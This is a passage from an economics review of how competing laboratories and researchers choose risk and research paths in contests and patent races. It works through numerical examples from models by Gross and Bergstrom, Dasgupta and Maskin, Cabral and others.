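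They also state that their results hold when laboratories choose risk and effort at the same time, but this seems wrong for two equal and unbiased laboratories. Suppose both have chosen the wide project and an effort of 0.141. If A secretly switches to the narrow project and raises its effort to 0.178, B does not react, and A's expected gain rises slightly, from 0.4901 to 0.4908. If both start with the narrow project, a laboratory that secretly switches to the wide one and adjusts its effort also raises its expected gain. When efforts are equal, a hidden change of spread never affects the odds, but adjusting effort afterwards always brings a small gain, so there is no pure equilibrium. This problem is specific to the neutral case. With three laboratories and one winner, a wider spread directly raises the chance of winning, whether or not anyone notices.

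A laboratory that thinks it is ahead has a reason to avoid risk, because greater risk makes an upset more likely. Overconfidence can therefore make competitors more cautious. Jacober and Santos-Pinto give a numerical example in which two equally able players each overestimate their own ability and choose between low and high risk (a standard deviation of 2 or 4). Once each imagines a lead of about one unit, both choose low risk, and their effort is about 1.38, compared with about 0.75 for unbiased players. If the imagined lead exceeds about 3.3 units, effort falls below the unbiased level because the players think they have practically won.

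Gambling can also raise effort when the contest would otherwise contain no luck. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) starts from a winner-take-all contest decided by effort alone, in which participants choose their effort at random and earn no profit. It then lets them take any fair gamble around what their effort produces, as long as the result stays above zero. This can raise both effort and earnings. The result is compatible with Hvide's because Hvide's contestants add risk to a contest that is already noisy. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) finds that when players choose their own luck, a winner-take-all prize maximizes expected effort for a wide variety of cost functions.

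### Costs of failure and rewards for ordinary results

In the first example, the laboratory lost nothing by scoring −4 instead of 1.9. But a very bad result may bankrupt a company or end a career. Suppose the prize for beating 2 is £10 million, and any score below −2 causes a separate loss. Switching from the conventional to the speculative project raises the chance of winning the prize by 13.6 percentage points. Because the distributions are symmetric, it raises the chance of the loss by the same amount, so the speculative project is the better choice only if the loss is less than £10 million. If only scores below −3 cause the loss, the laboratory would accept the gamble unless the loss were more than about £21 million.

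How much risk a decision-maker will take depends on how much of the loss they would bear. A company with limited liability cannot lose more than it has, so its owners may find a gamble attractive even when its creditors and customers do not. An employee may be in the opposite position. Fang and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Chevalier and Ellison, which found that young fund managers' risk of losing their jobs is especially sensitive to performance at the bottom of the ranking. The model by Fang and colleagues predicts that such managers will try to avoid last place by choosing portfolios that usually do slightly better than average, even though these portfolios occasionally do much worse.

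Payments for ordinary results also favour caution, though they may have to be large. Suppose the laboratory receives £10 million for scoring above 2 and a separate payment for any usable result, which means a score above −1. The speculative project is 13.6 percentage points more likely than the conventional one to score above 2, but 15.0 points less likely to score above −1. The payment for a usable result would have to exceed £9 million to make the conventional project the better choice. Pay for absolute performance does not always reduce risk, however, because a large bonus for exceptional output also encourages gambling. Fang and colleagues report Jin and Noe's finding that rank-based rewards and steep rewards for absolute performance each encourage risk when used alone, but moderate it when combined.

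### When failure looks like idleness

Scientists often seem more cautious than a model of top-heavy prizes would suggest. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers an explanation based on hidden effort. In its model, each scientist chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt, but the scientific community sees only the result. A riskier project is more likely to produce nothing publishable, but its publishable results are more valuable on average.

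If the community could see effort, it could pay every hard-working scientist the same whatever the outcome, and scientists would have no reason to avoid risk. When effort is hidden, equal pay would remove the incentive to work, so the community has to pay more for a publication than for a failure. But a project can fail because it was risky as well as because the scientist didn't work hard, so a reward that encourages effort also discourages risky projects.

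The community could counteract this by paying much more for major discoveries. But the scientists in the model dislike risking their livelihoods, and they set the rewards themselves. They prefer a more equal scheme, even though it produces less science.

In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, *r* is the probability that a project fails despite full effort, and a publishable result is worth *r* on average. A scientist working at full effort therefore produces *r*(1 − *r*) on average, which peaks at 0.25 when half of all projects fail. Under the reward scheme that scientists prefer, they take less risk and put in less effort, producing 0.203 on average. A planner who cared mainly about output could raise it to 0.25 with more unequal rewards, but the scientists would be worse off.

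Gross and Bergstrom prove that risk is too low when effort affects only whether a result is publishable. When effort also affects the quality of publishable results, they find the same pattern in an example but have no general proof. The model covers individuals and small teams, but not space missions or high-energy physics, where coordinating a huge team makes effort visible. It is not a tournament, because rewards depend on the value of each result rather than on rank.

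### Competing for the most exciting result

Rank-based rewards can push scientists back towards riskier projects. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models *N* researchers competing for *K* equal prizes, such as faculty jobs. Each researcher chooses a project that succeeds with probability *p*. Successful results are more exciting when *p* is lower, and failures are worth nothing. The prizes go to the most exciting successes, and any left over are not awarded.

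The researchers cannot all settle on the same project. If everyone chose a project with a 70 per cent chance of success, one of them could switch to one with a 69.9 per cent chance and outrank all the others whenever it succeeded. In equilibrium, their choices are therefore spread over a range of projects. With two researchers and one prize, the formulas give chances of success from 41 to 100 per cent, with half of the choices below 54 per cent. Each researcher wins 41 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if both had chosen projects that were certain to work.

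This is consistent with two equal players being the neutral case, because a project that either fails or succeeds is lopsided, like the one that scored 11 most of the time and 0 otherwise. By taking slightly more risk of failure, a researcher can outrank every safer success if the project works. The equilibrium is the same whether a riskier success is ten times as valuable or barely more exciting, so competition can encourage gambles that do little for science as well as gambles that do a lot.

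For the same reason, researchers take risks even when most of them will win. In a very large field, everyone chooses a success rate equal to the proportion of prizes. If there are enough prizes for 90 per cent of researchers, each picks a project with a 10 per cent chance of failure. A safer project would succeed more often, but it would rank below all the other successes, which already win every prize. Under the one-half rule, by contrast, researchers would take as little risk as possible when nine in ten win. Risk still increases as prizes become scarcer. A postdoc competing with nine others for three jobs may therefore want a much riskier project than a collaborator in a promotion contest that nine out of ten will win.

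Established researchers can often opt out of the contest. In another version of the model, any successful study can earn a reward of 1 in a specialist journal, while the most exciting quarter of all studies earn more in an elite journal. If the elite reward is 2, half of the researchers in a large field choose safe projects and the other half choose projects with a 50 per cent chance of success. Both choices are worth 1 on average. If the elite reward is 3, three-quarters of the researchers compete for it, with projects that have a one-in-three chance of success. At 4 or more, everyone competes and chooses a 25 per cent chance of success. A bigger elite reward thus increases risk by drawing in more competitors. Raising it above 4 has no further effect because everyone is already competing and the chance of success equals the proportion of places in the elite journal.

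The more skilled player tends to choose riskier projects in an older two-player game whose solution Gross and Bergstrom borrow. In that game, one player succeeds with probability *p* on a project where the other succeeds with probability *p*². A strong researcher can attempt harder problems without failing as often, while a weak one may do better to choose something certain and hope that the other fails. The advice to play safe from a strong position assumes that both contestants can take the same risks, so it may not apply when skill makes difficult projects more likely to succeed.

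All these results assume that judges can rank successful projects perfectly, but editors and hiring committees often disagree about which of two results is more exciting. Noisier judgement reduces what a researcher gains by succeeding at a riskier project, because a safer success may win the prize anyway. If judges could only tell success from failure, every researcher would choose the safest project available.

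## When a different research path raises the chance of winning

Laboratories that follow the same research path may fail together. A path that is less likely to succeed can then be the better choice, because it may succeed when rivals fail. This holds even if judges can only tell success from failure.

Suppose two laboratories compete for a £100 million prize for a battery that meets a fixed standard. Path A is an established chemistry that works with probability *a*. Path B is an unfamiliar one that works with a lower probability *b*. Laboratories on the same path succeed or fail together, while the outcomes of the two paths are independent. If both laboratories succeed, they split the prize, and if neither does, the sponsor pays nothing.

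A laboratory that succeeds gets the whole prize if its rival fails and half of it if its rival also succeeds. On average, therefore,

expected share of the prize = chance of success − ½ × chance that both succeed

If the rival is on A and the laboratory joins it, both succeed with probability *a*, so the laboratory expects *a*/2. On path B, it succeeds with probability *b*, but both succeed only with probability *ab*, so it expects *b* − *ab*/2. Switching to B pays when

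*b* > *a*/(2 − *a*)

If A has a 50 per cent chance of working, B needs a chance of more than one third. With a 40 per cent chance, for example, B is worth 30 per cent of the prize on average, compared with 25 per cent for A. If A has a 90 per cent chance, B needs 82 per cent.

B needs the smallest chance of success relative to A's when A is unlikely to work. The rival will then probably fail, so a success on B nearly always wins the whole prize, whereas a success on A is always shared. If A has a 10 per cent chance, B needs only 5.3 per cent, just over half as much. When A is almost certain to work, a success on B will usually result in a tie, so B must be nearly as likely to succeed as A.

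### More rivals on the main path

Now suppose there are *N* laboratories in all and the other *N* − 1 are on A. Joining them is worth *a*/*N*. On B, the laboratory takes the whole prize if B works and A fails, and gets 1/*N* of it if both work. Its expected share is *b*(1 − *a*) + *ab*/*N*, so switching pays when

*b* > *a*/(*N*(1 − *a*) + *a*)

| Chance that A works | Chance B needs: 2 laboratories | 3 laboratories | 10 laboratories |
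|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 9% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% | 47% |

If nine of ten laboratories choose path A, which has an even chance of working, the tenth does slightly better on a different path, even one with only a one-in-ten chance of success. Half the time the other nine all fail, and the tenth then has no competition if its own path works. If it also chose A, it could hope for only a tenth of the prize.

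### A guaranteed prize

Some sponsors award the prize even if nobody meets the standard. Suppose the sponsor draws lots when everyone fails. Two laboratories on A then have an equal chance of winning, 1/2 each. If one of them switches to B, its chance is

*b*(1 − *a*) + *ab*/2 + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/2 = 1/2 + (*b* − *a*)/2

This is below one half whenever B is less likely to work than A, so the laboratory should stay on A. If the two paths are equally good, the choice makes no difference.

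When the prize depends on success, two laboratories on the same path risk failing together and leaving the money unclaimed. Splitting up makes it more likely that one of them will collect it. A guaranteed prize removes this gain, because one laboratory can then improve its chance only at the other's expense. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, reached the related conclusion that under winner-take-all patents neither the firms nor society has any preference for correlation in itself.

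With more rivals, choosing a different path can raise a laboratory's chance of winning even if the prize is guaranteed to be awarded. The bar becomes *a*/(*N*(1 − *a*) + 2*a* − 1), which is 0.1 for ten laboratories when *a* is 0.5. For any *N*, guaranteeing the prize changes the bar exactly as removing one rival would, so these ten laboratories face the same bar as nine competing for a prize that requires success. The advantage of a different path in large fields fits the finding in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* that low correlation helps when fewer than half the contestants win.

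A laboratory that is behind can also benefit from choosing a different path, even with only two laboratories and a guaranteed prize. If the rival would win every tie because of its lead, the trailing laboratory can never win on A, so any independent path with some chance of success is better.

A guaranteed prize discourages switching to a less promising path in this model, but it encourages risk in the contest for exciting results that Gross and Bergstrom studied. In their model, if the prize goes to one of the two researchers at random when both fail, the lowest chance of success that either would accept falls from 41 per cent to one third. The projects are independent and a riskier success outranks a safer one, so the lottery's only effect is to reduce the loss from failing. In the two-path model, all successes rank equally, and the only reason to choose B is that it may work when A does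 not.

Prizes that grow with the quality of the winning result also reward firms for taking different research paths. In the main model of *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987), the winner receives the full social value of its result. When two firms' results are less correlated, the better one is worth more on average, so each of two equal firms gains from choosing a path less like the other's if doing so costs nothing.

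### How laboratories divide between the paths

Each laboratory that moves to B makes B more crowded and A less so. Suppose *n* laboratories are on A and *m* are on B, and the prize again requires success. If both paths work, everyone gets the same share, so this case does not affect the choice. What matters is how many laboratories share the prize when only one path works. A works alone with probability *a*(1 − *b*) and B works alone with probability *b*(1 − *a*), so the two paths are equally attractive when

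*a*(1 − *b*)/*n* = *b*(1 − *a*)/*m*

The number of laboratories on each path is then proportional to the path's odds, which are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. If A has a 50 per cent chance of success and B a 30 per cent chance, their odds are 1 and about 0.43, so seven of ten laboratories are on A and three are on B.

With fewer laboratories, the split cannot always match this proportion exactly. In equilibrium, no laboratory would do better by switching paths, given the crowding its move would add. The table gives the equilibrium for the same two paths.

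| Laboratories | On A | On B | Expected share on A | Expected share on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% | – |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 22.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 15.4% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 11.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

With three laboratories, the one on B has a slightly lower expected share than the others, but its share would fall to 16.7 per cent if it joined them on A. With four, the one on B has the highest expected share. If a second laboratory moved to B, it would have to share B's successes, and its expected share would fall from 15.4 to 11.3 per cent.

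The model predicts how many laboratories take each path, but not which ones. Suppose there are two laboratories and B has a 40 per cent chance, so that each prefers the path its rival does not take. If they split up, the one on A expects 40 per cent of the prize and the one on B expects 30 per cent, so both would rather be on A. If one laboratory can publicly commit to A, its rival does best to take B. If they have to choose at the same time without communicating, each picks A with probability 0.8 in the symmetric equilibrium. They then choose the same path 68 per cent of the time, and each expects 28 per cent of the prize, which is less than the 30 per cent that the laboratory on B would expect if they split up.

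In practice, paths may overlap. Two laboratories might use the same electrolyte but different electrodes. Dasgupta and Maskin arrange projects along a line, with the most promising one in the middle. The closer together two firms' projects are, the more highly correlated their results, so a firm can accept a slightly lower chance of success to make its result a little more independent of its rival's. Suppose the line has length 1, and the chance of success is 40 per cent in the middle and falls with the square of the distance from it, to 30 per cent at either end. Suppose also that the correlation is 1 minus the distance between the two projects, and that the firms split the prize if both succeed. The firms then settle 0.38 apart, on opposite sides of the middle. Each has a 38.5 per cent chance of success, and the correlation between their results is 0.62. Each expects 24 per cent of the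 prize, compared with 20 per cent if both had chosen the middle.

### When only one path can be right

Dasgupta and Maskin remark that basic research sometimes has only one right approach, though nobody knows in advance which it is. If one path succeeds, the other must fail, so their results are negatively correlated. A laboratory on B therefore never has to share the prize with a rival on A. With two laboratories, the chance of success that B must exceed to be the better choice falls from *a*/(2 − *a*), the threshold for independent paths, to *a*/2. If A has a 50 per cent chance of being right, B needs more than 25 per cent. But the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so B can exceed the threshold only if A's chance is below two thirds.

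*Diversification and Information in Contests* (Lemus and Temnyalov, 2023) models a contest in which each contestant divides its money among several approaches, only one of which is right. A contestant's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on the right approach. Each approach is therefore like a separate ratio contest whose prize is the full prize multiplied by the chance that the approach is right. In equilibrium, contestants spend on each approach in proportion to that chance.

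Suppose the prize is £100 million and three approaches have chances of success of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Two contestants together spend £30 million, £15 million and £5 million on them. With ten contestants, the amounts rise to £54 million, £27 million and £9 million. The proportions stay the same whatever the prize or the number of contestants. Even the least promising approach gets some money, because a contestant who spends a little on an approach that others neglect gains a large share of its potential winnings.

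### The extra cost of an unusual path

So far, both paths have cost the same. But an unfamiliar chemistry may need new equipment, unusual materials and staff who are hard to find, so Dasgupta and Maskin assume that costs rise as a project moves away from the standard one. In the two-laboratory example with *a* at 0.5, if B costs £5 million more than A, the chance of success B needs to be worth choosing rises from 33 to 40 per cent. If B costs £10 million more, it rises to 47 per cent. With ten laboratories, an extra £5 million raises it from 9 to 18 per cent.

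If two independent paths each work with probability *a*, switching away from a single rival's path raises a laboratory's expected share of the prize by *a*(1 − *a*)/2. For a £100 million prize, the gain is at most £12.5 million, when *a* is 0.5, and falls to £4.5 million when *a* is 0.9 or 0.1. A long shot is the easiest main path to leave if B costs no more than A. This is no longer true if B costs several million pounds more, because laboratories on a long-shot path expect to win little in any case and so gain little from avoiding a tie.

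Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, isolates the effect of cost by making all approaches equally likely to be the right one. Suppose two firms compete for £100 million, and each can pursue as many of a hundred approaches as it likes. An approach that only one firm pursues gives that firm a 1 per cent chance of winning, which is worth £1 million. If both pursue it, it is worth £500,000 to each. Both firms therefore pursue every approach that costs less than £500,000, one firm pursues each approach that costs between £500,000 and £1 million, and neither pursues anything more expensive. In general, Letina finds that fewer firms develop the costlier approaches.

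How much firms duplicate cheap approaches depends on what each earns if both succeed. If competition would cut their profits to £20 million each, the cost below which both try the same approach falls to £200,000. Letina accordingly finds that tougher competition between firms reduces duplication.

*Research Joint Ventures* (2022) finds the same two cut-offs for two firms that borrow to fund their research. Although the firms are identical, only one of them takes on each project of intermediate cost. These projects can be divided between the firms in different ways, so there are many equilibria. A higher cost of borrowing reduces duplication, but it also reduces the chance that either firm finds the innovation.

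### Rivals who copy a success

A laboratory that succeeds alone may not keep the whole prize if others can copy its result, and sometimes they can do so without seeing how it was done. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that at the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organizations could have made one just from knowing that it was possible.

The effect of copying on the choice of path depends on who can copy. Suppose again that *a* is 0.5 and the only rival is on A. If the rival can copy a success on B and take a quarter of the prize, but the laboratory on B cannot copy in return, the chance of success that B needs to be worth choosing rises from 33 to 40 per cent. If the rival can take half, B needs a 50 per cent chance, the same as A's. B's independence then has no value, because being the only one to succeed earns the laboratory no more than a tie.

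If both laboratories can copy, the chance of success that B needs falls instead. It is only 25 per cent when the copier gets a quarter of the prize, because the laboratory on B now earns something when A works and B fails, and so gives up less by leaving A. If the copier gets half, the laboratories share every success equally, so any independent path with some chance of working is better than duplicating the rival's research.

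But a laboratory that can copy for half the prize may prefer not to do research at all. In the two-laboratory example, it would expect 25 per cent of the prize if it waited to copy its rival on A. Researching path B, with a 40 per cent chance of success, would raise this to 35 per cent, a gain of £10 million. Without copying, the gain would have been £30 million, because a laboratory that did no research would have won nothing. In a field of ten where everyone shares equally in any success, research on B is worth only £2 million to the laboratory that does it, compared with £22 million without copying. Fast imitation by everyone therefore discourages duplication but also makes exploring an unusual path less profitable.

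Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, in *Experimentation, Patents, and Innovation*, analyse the resulting incentive to wait. Each of two firms has its own project and can see whether the other's has succeeded. Suppose each project has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a successful project is worth 100 to a firm that uses it alone or 60 to each firm if both use it. If both firms start immediately, each expects 30. A firm that waits a moment can copy its rival's success or, if the rival fails, try its own project. It expects 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30, or 39, while the firm that went first expects 0.3 × 60, or 18.

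Each firm would therefore like the other to go first. In the symmetric equilibrium, both delay for a random time. With these numbers and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the average wait before either firm starts is almost six years. A payment from the copier to the innovator can remove the delay. If copying costs more than 30, a firm does better to try its own project, so neither has a reason to wait.

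Copying also affects how long firms stay on a path they already share. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, model two firms that choose between an established method that will work eventually and an innovative one that is either faster or useless. The innovative method is equally good or bad for both firms, so a failure by either firm makes both more pessimistic about it. The first firm to succeed gets a fraction α of the prize and its rival gets the rest. α is close to 1 when patents are strong and close to one half when copying is easy.

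If the firms are equally able, they abandon the innovative method at the same moment, whatever α is. This agrees with the two-path model, in which two equal rivals gain nothing from choosing different paths when someone is sure to win the prize. If one firm is better at the innovative method, the weaker firm abandons it first, at a time that depends on α. If the weaker firm stays without succeeding, it adds to the evidence against the method, and the stronger firm gives up sooner. This helps the weaker firm if the winner takes everything, but hurts it if it would share in the stronger firm's success.

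If the established method succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the two effects in Das and Klein's formula balance when the winner keeps 60 per cent of the prize. If the winner keeps less, as when the firms can copy each other, the weaker firm leaves its rival on the innovative method and switches to the established one before its own chance of a breakthrough justifies the move. If the winner keeps more, as under strong patents, the weaker firm stays on the innovative method with its rival for longer than that chance justifies.

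### Uncertainty about which path is better

A laboratory may not know the chances these calculations require. If it is uncertain only about B and is indifferent to risk, it can use the average chance. A path whose chance is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent is worth the same as one with a 40 per cent chance.

But two paths that look very different may still depend on the same unknown. Suppose the sponsor's standard is equally likely to be easy or hard to meet. If it is easy, A works 90 per cent of the time and B 72 per cent. If it is hard, A works 10 per cent of the time and B 8 per cent. The averages are 50 and 40 per cent. If the paths were independent, both would work 20 per cent of the time, and the laboratory's expected share would be 30 per cent on B, compared with 25 per cent on A. Since both paths are more likely to work when the standard is easy, the chance that both work is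 actually 33 per cent, which reduces the expected share on B to 23.6 per cent. The laboratory should therefore stay on A.

A rival is also harder to avoid when its choice is unknown. Suppose exactly one of two paths, A and B, is right, and both are equally likely before any tests. Both laboratories see the same test result, which points to A and is correct 60 per cent of the time. If the rival follows the test, a laboratory expects 30 per cent of the prize on A and 40 per cent on B, so it should choose B despite the evidence for A.

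Now suppose each laboratory runs its own test of the same reliability and keeps the result secret. If its rival follows its own test, a laboratory whose test points to A has a 42 per cent chance of winning if it chooses A and a 28 per cent chance if it chooses B. Choosing B may not avoid the rival, because if B is right, the rival's test has probably pointed there too. Each laboratory should therefore follow its own test, and they take different paths only when their tests disagree, which happens 48 per cent of the time.

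A laboratory that can see its rivals' failures gains further evidence about which path is right. In *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004), two firms choose between two projects in each period, and each can observe the other's past choices. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of being the right path, and each laboratory on the right path has an even chance of success each year, independently of the others. If two laboratories spend a year on A without success, the chance that A is right falls to 27 per cent, and B becomes the more promising path.

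Such evidence is harder to interpret when results take years to arrive. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) cite the search for planets outside the solar system. Several teams had been looking without success since the 1970s when Michel Mayor began developing a new spectrograph, ELODIE, in 1990. He and a doctoral student, Didier Queloz, used it to make the first discovery in 1995. For a student choosing a topic in the early 1980s, the lack of results could have meant that the search was hopeless, or that another team was about to succeed.

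## How leaders and followers choose their paths

A laboratory that is behind its rival has more reason to take a different research path than one that is level with its rival. The gain depends on how far behind it is and how closely its luck is correlated with the leader's.

Suppose the laggard's expected result is one unit below the leader's, and each result includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If both follow the same path, they share much of that noise, and with a correlation of 0.8 between their noise terms, the laggard wins 5.7 per cent of the time. If the laggard takes an independent path instead, it wins 24 per cent of the time. Even if that path lowers its expected result by a further 0.3, the laggard still wins 18 per cent of the time.

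For a gap of *d* and a correlation of ρ, the difference between the two results has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ)), so

laggard's chance of winning = 1 − Φ(*d*/√(2(1 − ρ)))

In the example, the laggard does better on an independent path than by copying the leader, as long as the move lowers its average by less than 1.24 units. The leader prefers that both be on the same path, because its chance of winning falls from 94 to 76 per cent if the laggard moves to an independent one. The leader would give up as much as 0.55 units of its own average to follow the laggard and restore the correlation.

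### A race between two paths

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) studies this conflict in a race that never ends. Two firms climb a quality ladder. In each period, each firm spends a fixed research budget on path A or path B and moves up one step if the path works. As in the battery example, firms on the same path succeed or fail together, while results on different paths are independent. Cabral gives the example of two laboratories testing ceramics for a better superconductor, where success depends on the material and not on who tests it. A firm's profit in each period depends only on how many steps ahead or behind it is, and the two firms' profits always add up to the same total.

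Suppose the total is £100 million a year. The leader earns all of it, and firms that are level earn half each. Each path works half the time, and a pound next year is worth 90 pence today. The table gives the equilibrium value of each position as an average yearly profit, with later years weighted less.

| Position | Profit this year | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps behind | £0 | £8 million |
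| One step behind | £0 | £20 million |
| Level | £50 million | £50 million |
| One step ahead | £100 million | £80 million |
| Two steps ahead | £100 million | £92 million |

A leader one step ahead would gain £12 million from another step but lose £30 million if the laggard caught up. Its value function, which gives the worth of each position in the race, is therefore concave, meaning that each further step adds less than the one before. The leader already earns the most it can, so in Cabral's phrase "things can only get worse". Its average earnings are below that maximum only because the laggard may catch up. The laggard earns nothing now, so its earnings can only rise. It would gain £30 million by catching up and lose only £12 million by falling another step behind, which makes its value function convex.

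When both firms choose the same path, the gap between them doesn't change. When they choose different paths, the gap has a one-in-four chance of widening by a step and the same chance of narrowing by a step. On average, the leader loses £4.5 million when the paths differ, and the laggard gains the same amount. The leader therefore wants to choose the same path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose a different one.

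Neither firm can settle on one path. If the laggard always chose A, the leader would choose A too, and the laggard would then do better on B. The game is like matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each firm chooses each path half the time, so they are on the same path in half of all periods.

### How the lead grows

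Now suppose path A works 60 per cent of the time and path B still works 50 per cent of the time. If the leader continued to choose each path equally often, the laggard would always take A, because A works more often and is no more likely to be the leader's choice. The laggard is willing to take B only if the leader takes A more than half the time, and the leader is willing to take B only if the laggard is usually on B. In equilibrium, the leader takes A 72 per cent of the time and the laggard takes it only 28 per cent of the time. Because the leader is more often on the better path, its lead grows on average, which economists call increasing dominance.

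The next table gives the equilibrium for other values of A's chance of success, with B's held at 50 per cent.

| Chance that A works | Leader on A | Laggard on A | Average growth of the lead, in steps a year | Chance that a laggard one step behind ever draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 55% | 61% | 39% | 0.01 | 92% |
| 60% | 72% | 28% | 0.04 | 75% |
| 70% | 86% | 14% | 0.14 | 45% |
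| 80% | 93% | 7% | 0.26 | 25% |

Cabral's theorem covers only cases where A is slightly better than B, and there the effect is small. With a 55 per cent chance for A, the lead takes almost a century on average to grow by one step. In this example the effect gets much stronger as A improves, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this in general.

The laggard has good reason to use the worse path. If it always joined the leader on A, the gap would never change. On the worse path it falls further behind on average, but it has a chance to catch up. If it does draw level, it no longer has a reason to differ, so both firms choose A every time and stay level, as two equal laboratories did when the sponsor was sure to award the prize.

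Older explanations of increasing dominance depend on effort. If two firms earn more in total when they are far apart, the leader has more to gain by pulling away than the laggard has to lose, so the leader works harder. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find this pattern in a two-stage patent race, where the leader does research more intensively than the follower and both speed up if the follower catches up. Cabral fixes the budgets and the total profit to exclude this effect. Both mechanisms could operate in the same race, and the leader would then have a larger budget as well as a more promising path.

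### What the result depends on

Cabral writes that both firms choose A if it is much better than B. This can be true when the laggard still earns something, because it can lose more by falling further behind. The claim fails for a laggard that earns nothing, like the one in the example, because copying the leader would keep its profit at zero for good and even a very poor alternative is worth trying. With A at 80 per cent and B at 50, the laggard still chooses B 93 per cent of the time.

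How profits rise with the size of the lead also matters. Suppose a one-step lead earns £55 million and a two-step lead earns £100 million, and the firms care almost entirely about next year. A leader one step ahead would gain £45 million from another step and lose only £5 million if the laggard caught up. The leader now wants to gamble by taking a different path from the laggard, and the laggard wants to copy the leader. The leader ends up on the worse path more often, and the gap shrinks on average. Cabral proves that the lead grows once it is so large that a further step adds nothing to the leader's profit. For smaller leads, the proofs assume either very patient firms or very impatient ones whose profits rise by less with each further step.

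Cabral also assumes that firms' results are equally correlated whichever path they share. If sharing B made their results more correlated than sharing A did, the lead might shrink.

The firms also choose at the same time. Cabral conjectures that dominance would be stronger if the leader could see the laggard's choice first, and weaker if the laggard could see the leader's. In the example, a leader that could see the laggard's choice would always copy it, which would keep its lead but not extend it. A laggard that could see the leader's choice would always take the other path. With A at 60 per cent, the leader would then take A every year, and its lead would grow by 0.1 steps a year instead of 0.04. Yet the laggard's average profit would rise from £18 million to £20 million, because it would have a chance to catch up every year. The conjecture therefore seems right about profits but not about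 the average size of the lead.

The model's most important restriction is probably that it has only two firms. Cabral compares the model to sailing. When two boats race, the leader covers the other boat, copying its moves so that both meet the same wind. In a larger fleet, the leader cannot cover every boat, and the best strategy is far more complicated.

### Choosing how much risk to take

The leader in Cabral's race can avoid risk only by guessing what the laggard will do. In other models, each firm chooses the variance of its own progress, so the leader can avoid risk whatever its rival does. For one such model, *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. This formalizes the intuition from sport that the laggard has nothing to lose.

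Park (1987) had earlier reached a similar conclusion about development times in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, which models a two-stage race between two firms with different potential for innovation. The leader invests more, both firms compete harder in the later stage, and the follower is more likely than the leader to prefer a riskier path over a safer one that needs the same effort on average. For example, if the leader will finish in four years, a follower whose path takes exactly five years is certain to lose. A path that takes either two or eight years, with equal chances, also averages five years but wins half the time.

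Tsetlin and colleagues advise contestants to gamble when weak and play safe when strong. They count a low average, a large handicap and poor results in earlier rounds as forms of weakness, so a laboratory may be in a weak position without having fallen behind during the race. They also find cases between weakness and strength in which neither the highest nor the lowest variability is best.

In a two-round contest, moderate risk in the first round can give the best chance of success. Suppose a contestant must finish above a fixed target and initially expects to finish exactly on it. In each round it can choose any standard deviation from 1 to 4 for that round's result. If it is above the target after the first round, it will choose 1 to protect its lead, and if it is below, it will choose 4 to try to catch up. Choosing 2 in the first round gives it a 60.2 per cent chance of finishing above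 the target, compared with 58.6 per cent for either 1 or 4. With a very small standard deviation it is unlikely to build much of a lead, and with a very large one it may fall too far behind to recover.

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study a continuous race in which firms can affect the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks while the race is close, so one soon becomes dominant.

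Two firms cannot both gain from a riskier race if their total profit is fixed, because whatever helps one hurts the other. For both to want more risk, they must earn more in total when one is clearly ahead. This is plausible for firms whose products compete closely, since a clear leader may be able to charge more than either of two evenly matched firms could. It is less plausible for laboratories competing for a fixed prize.

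The models largely agree about a laggard that is far behind, but not about a close race. Attitudes to risk complicate close races further. *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management* (Basak and Makarov, 2011) models two risk-averse investment managers who compete for clients. When their results are close, they gamble in opposite directions, with the more cautious manager taking less risk than they would without a rival and the bolder one taking more. A fairly risk-averse manager who is well ahead moves towards the rival's usual portfolio, much like Cabral's leader, but a bolder manager moves away from it. In some cases there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, because the managers cannot agree on which of them will come out ahead.

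### When both can take the same gamble

A leader may also have to choose between low variance and high correlation with the laggard. Suppose the leader is one unit ahead, and each laboratory can choose either a safe project with no noise or a risky one with a standard deviation of 1. The laggard is certain to lose if both choose the safe project, so it takes the risky one. If the leader stays safe, it wins 84 per cent of the time. If it also takes the risky project, its chance of winning depends on the correlation between the two projects' outcomes.

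| Correlation between the risky projects | Leader wins if it stays safe | Leader wins if it also takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 94% |

When the correlation is below one half, the leader should play safe, as in most models of variance. When it is above one half, the leader should take the same gamble as the laggard. But the laggard then has its best chance of an upset if it plays safe while the leader gambles, so the contest becomes a game of matching pennies again.

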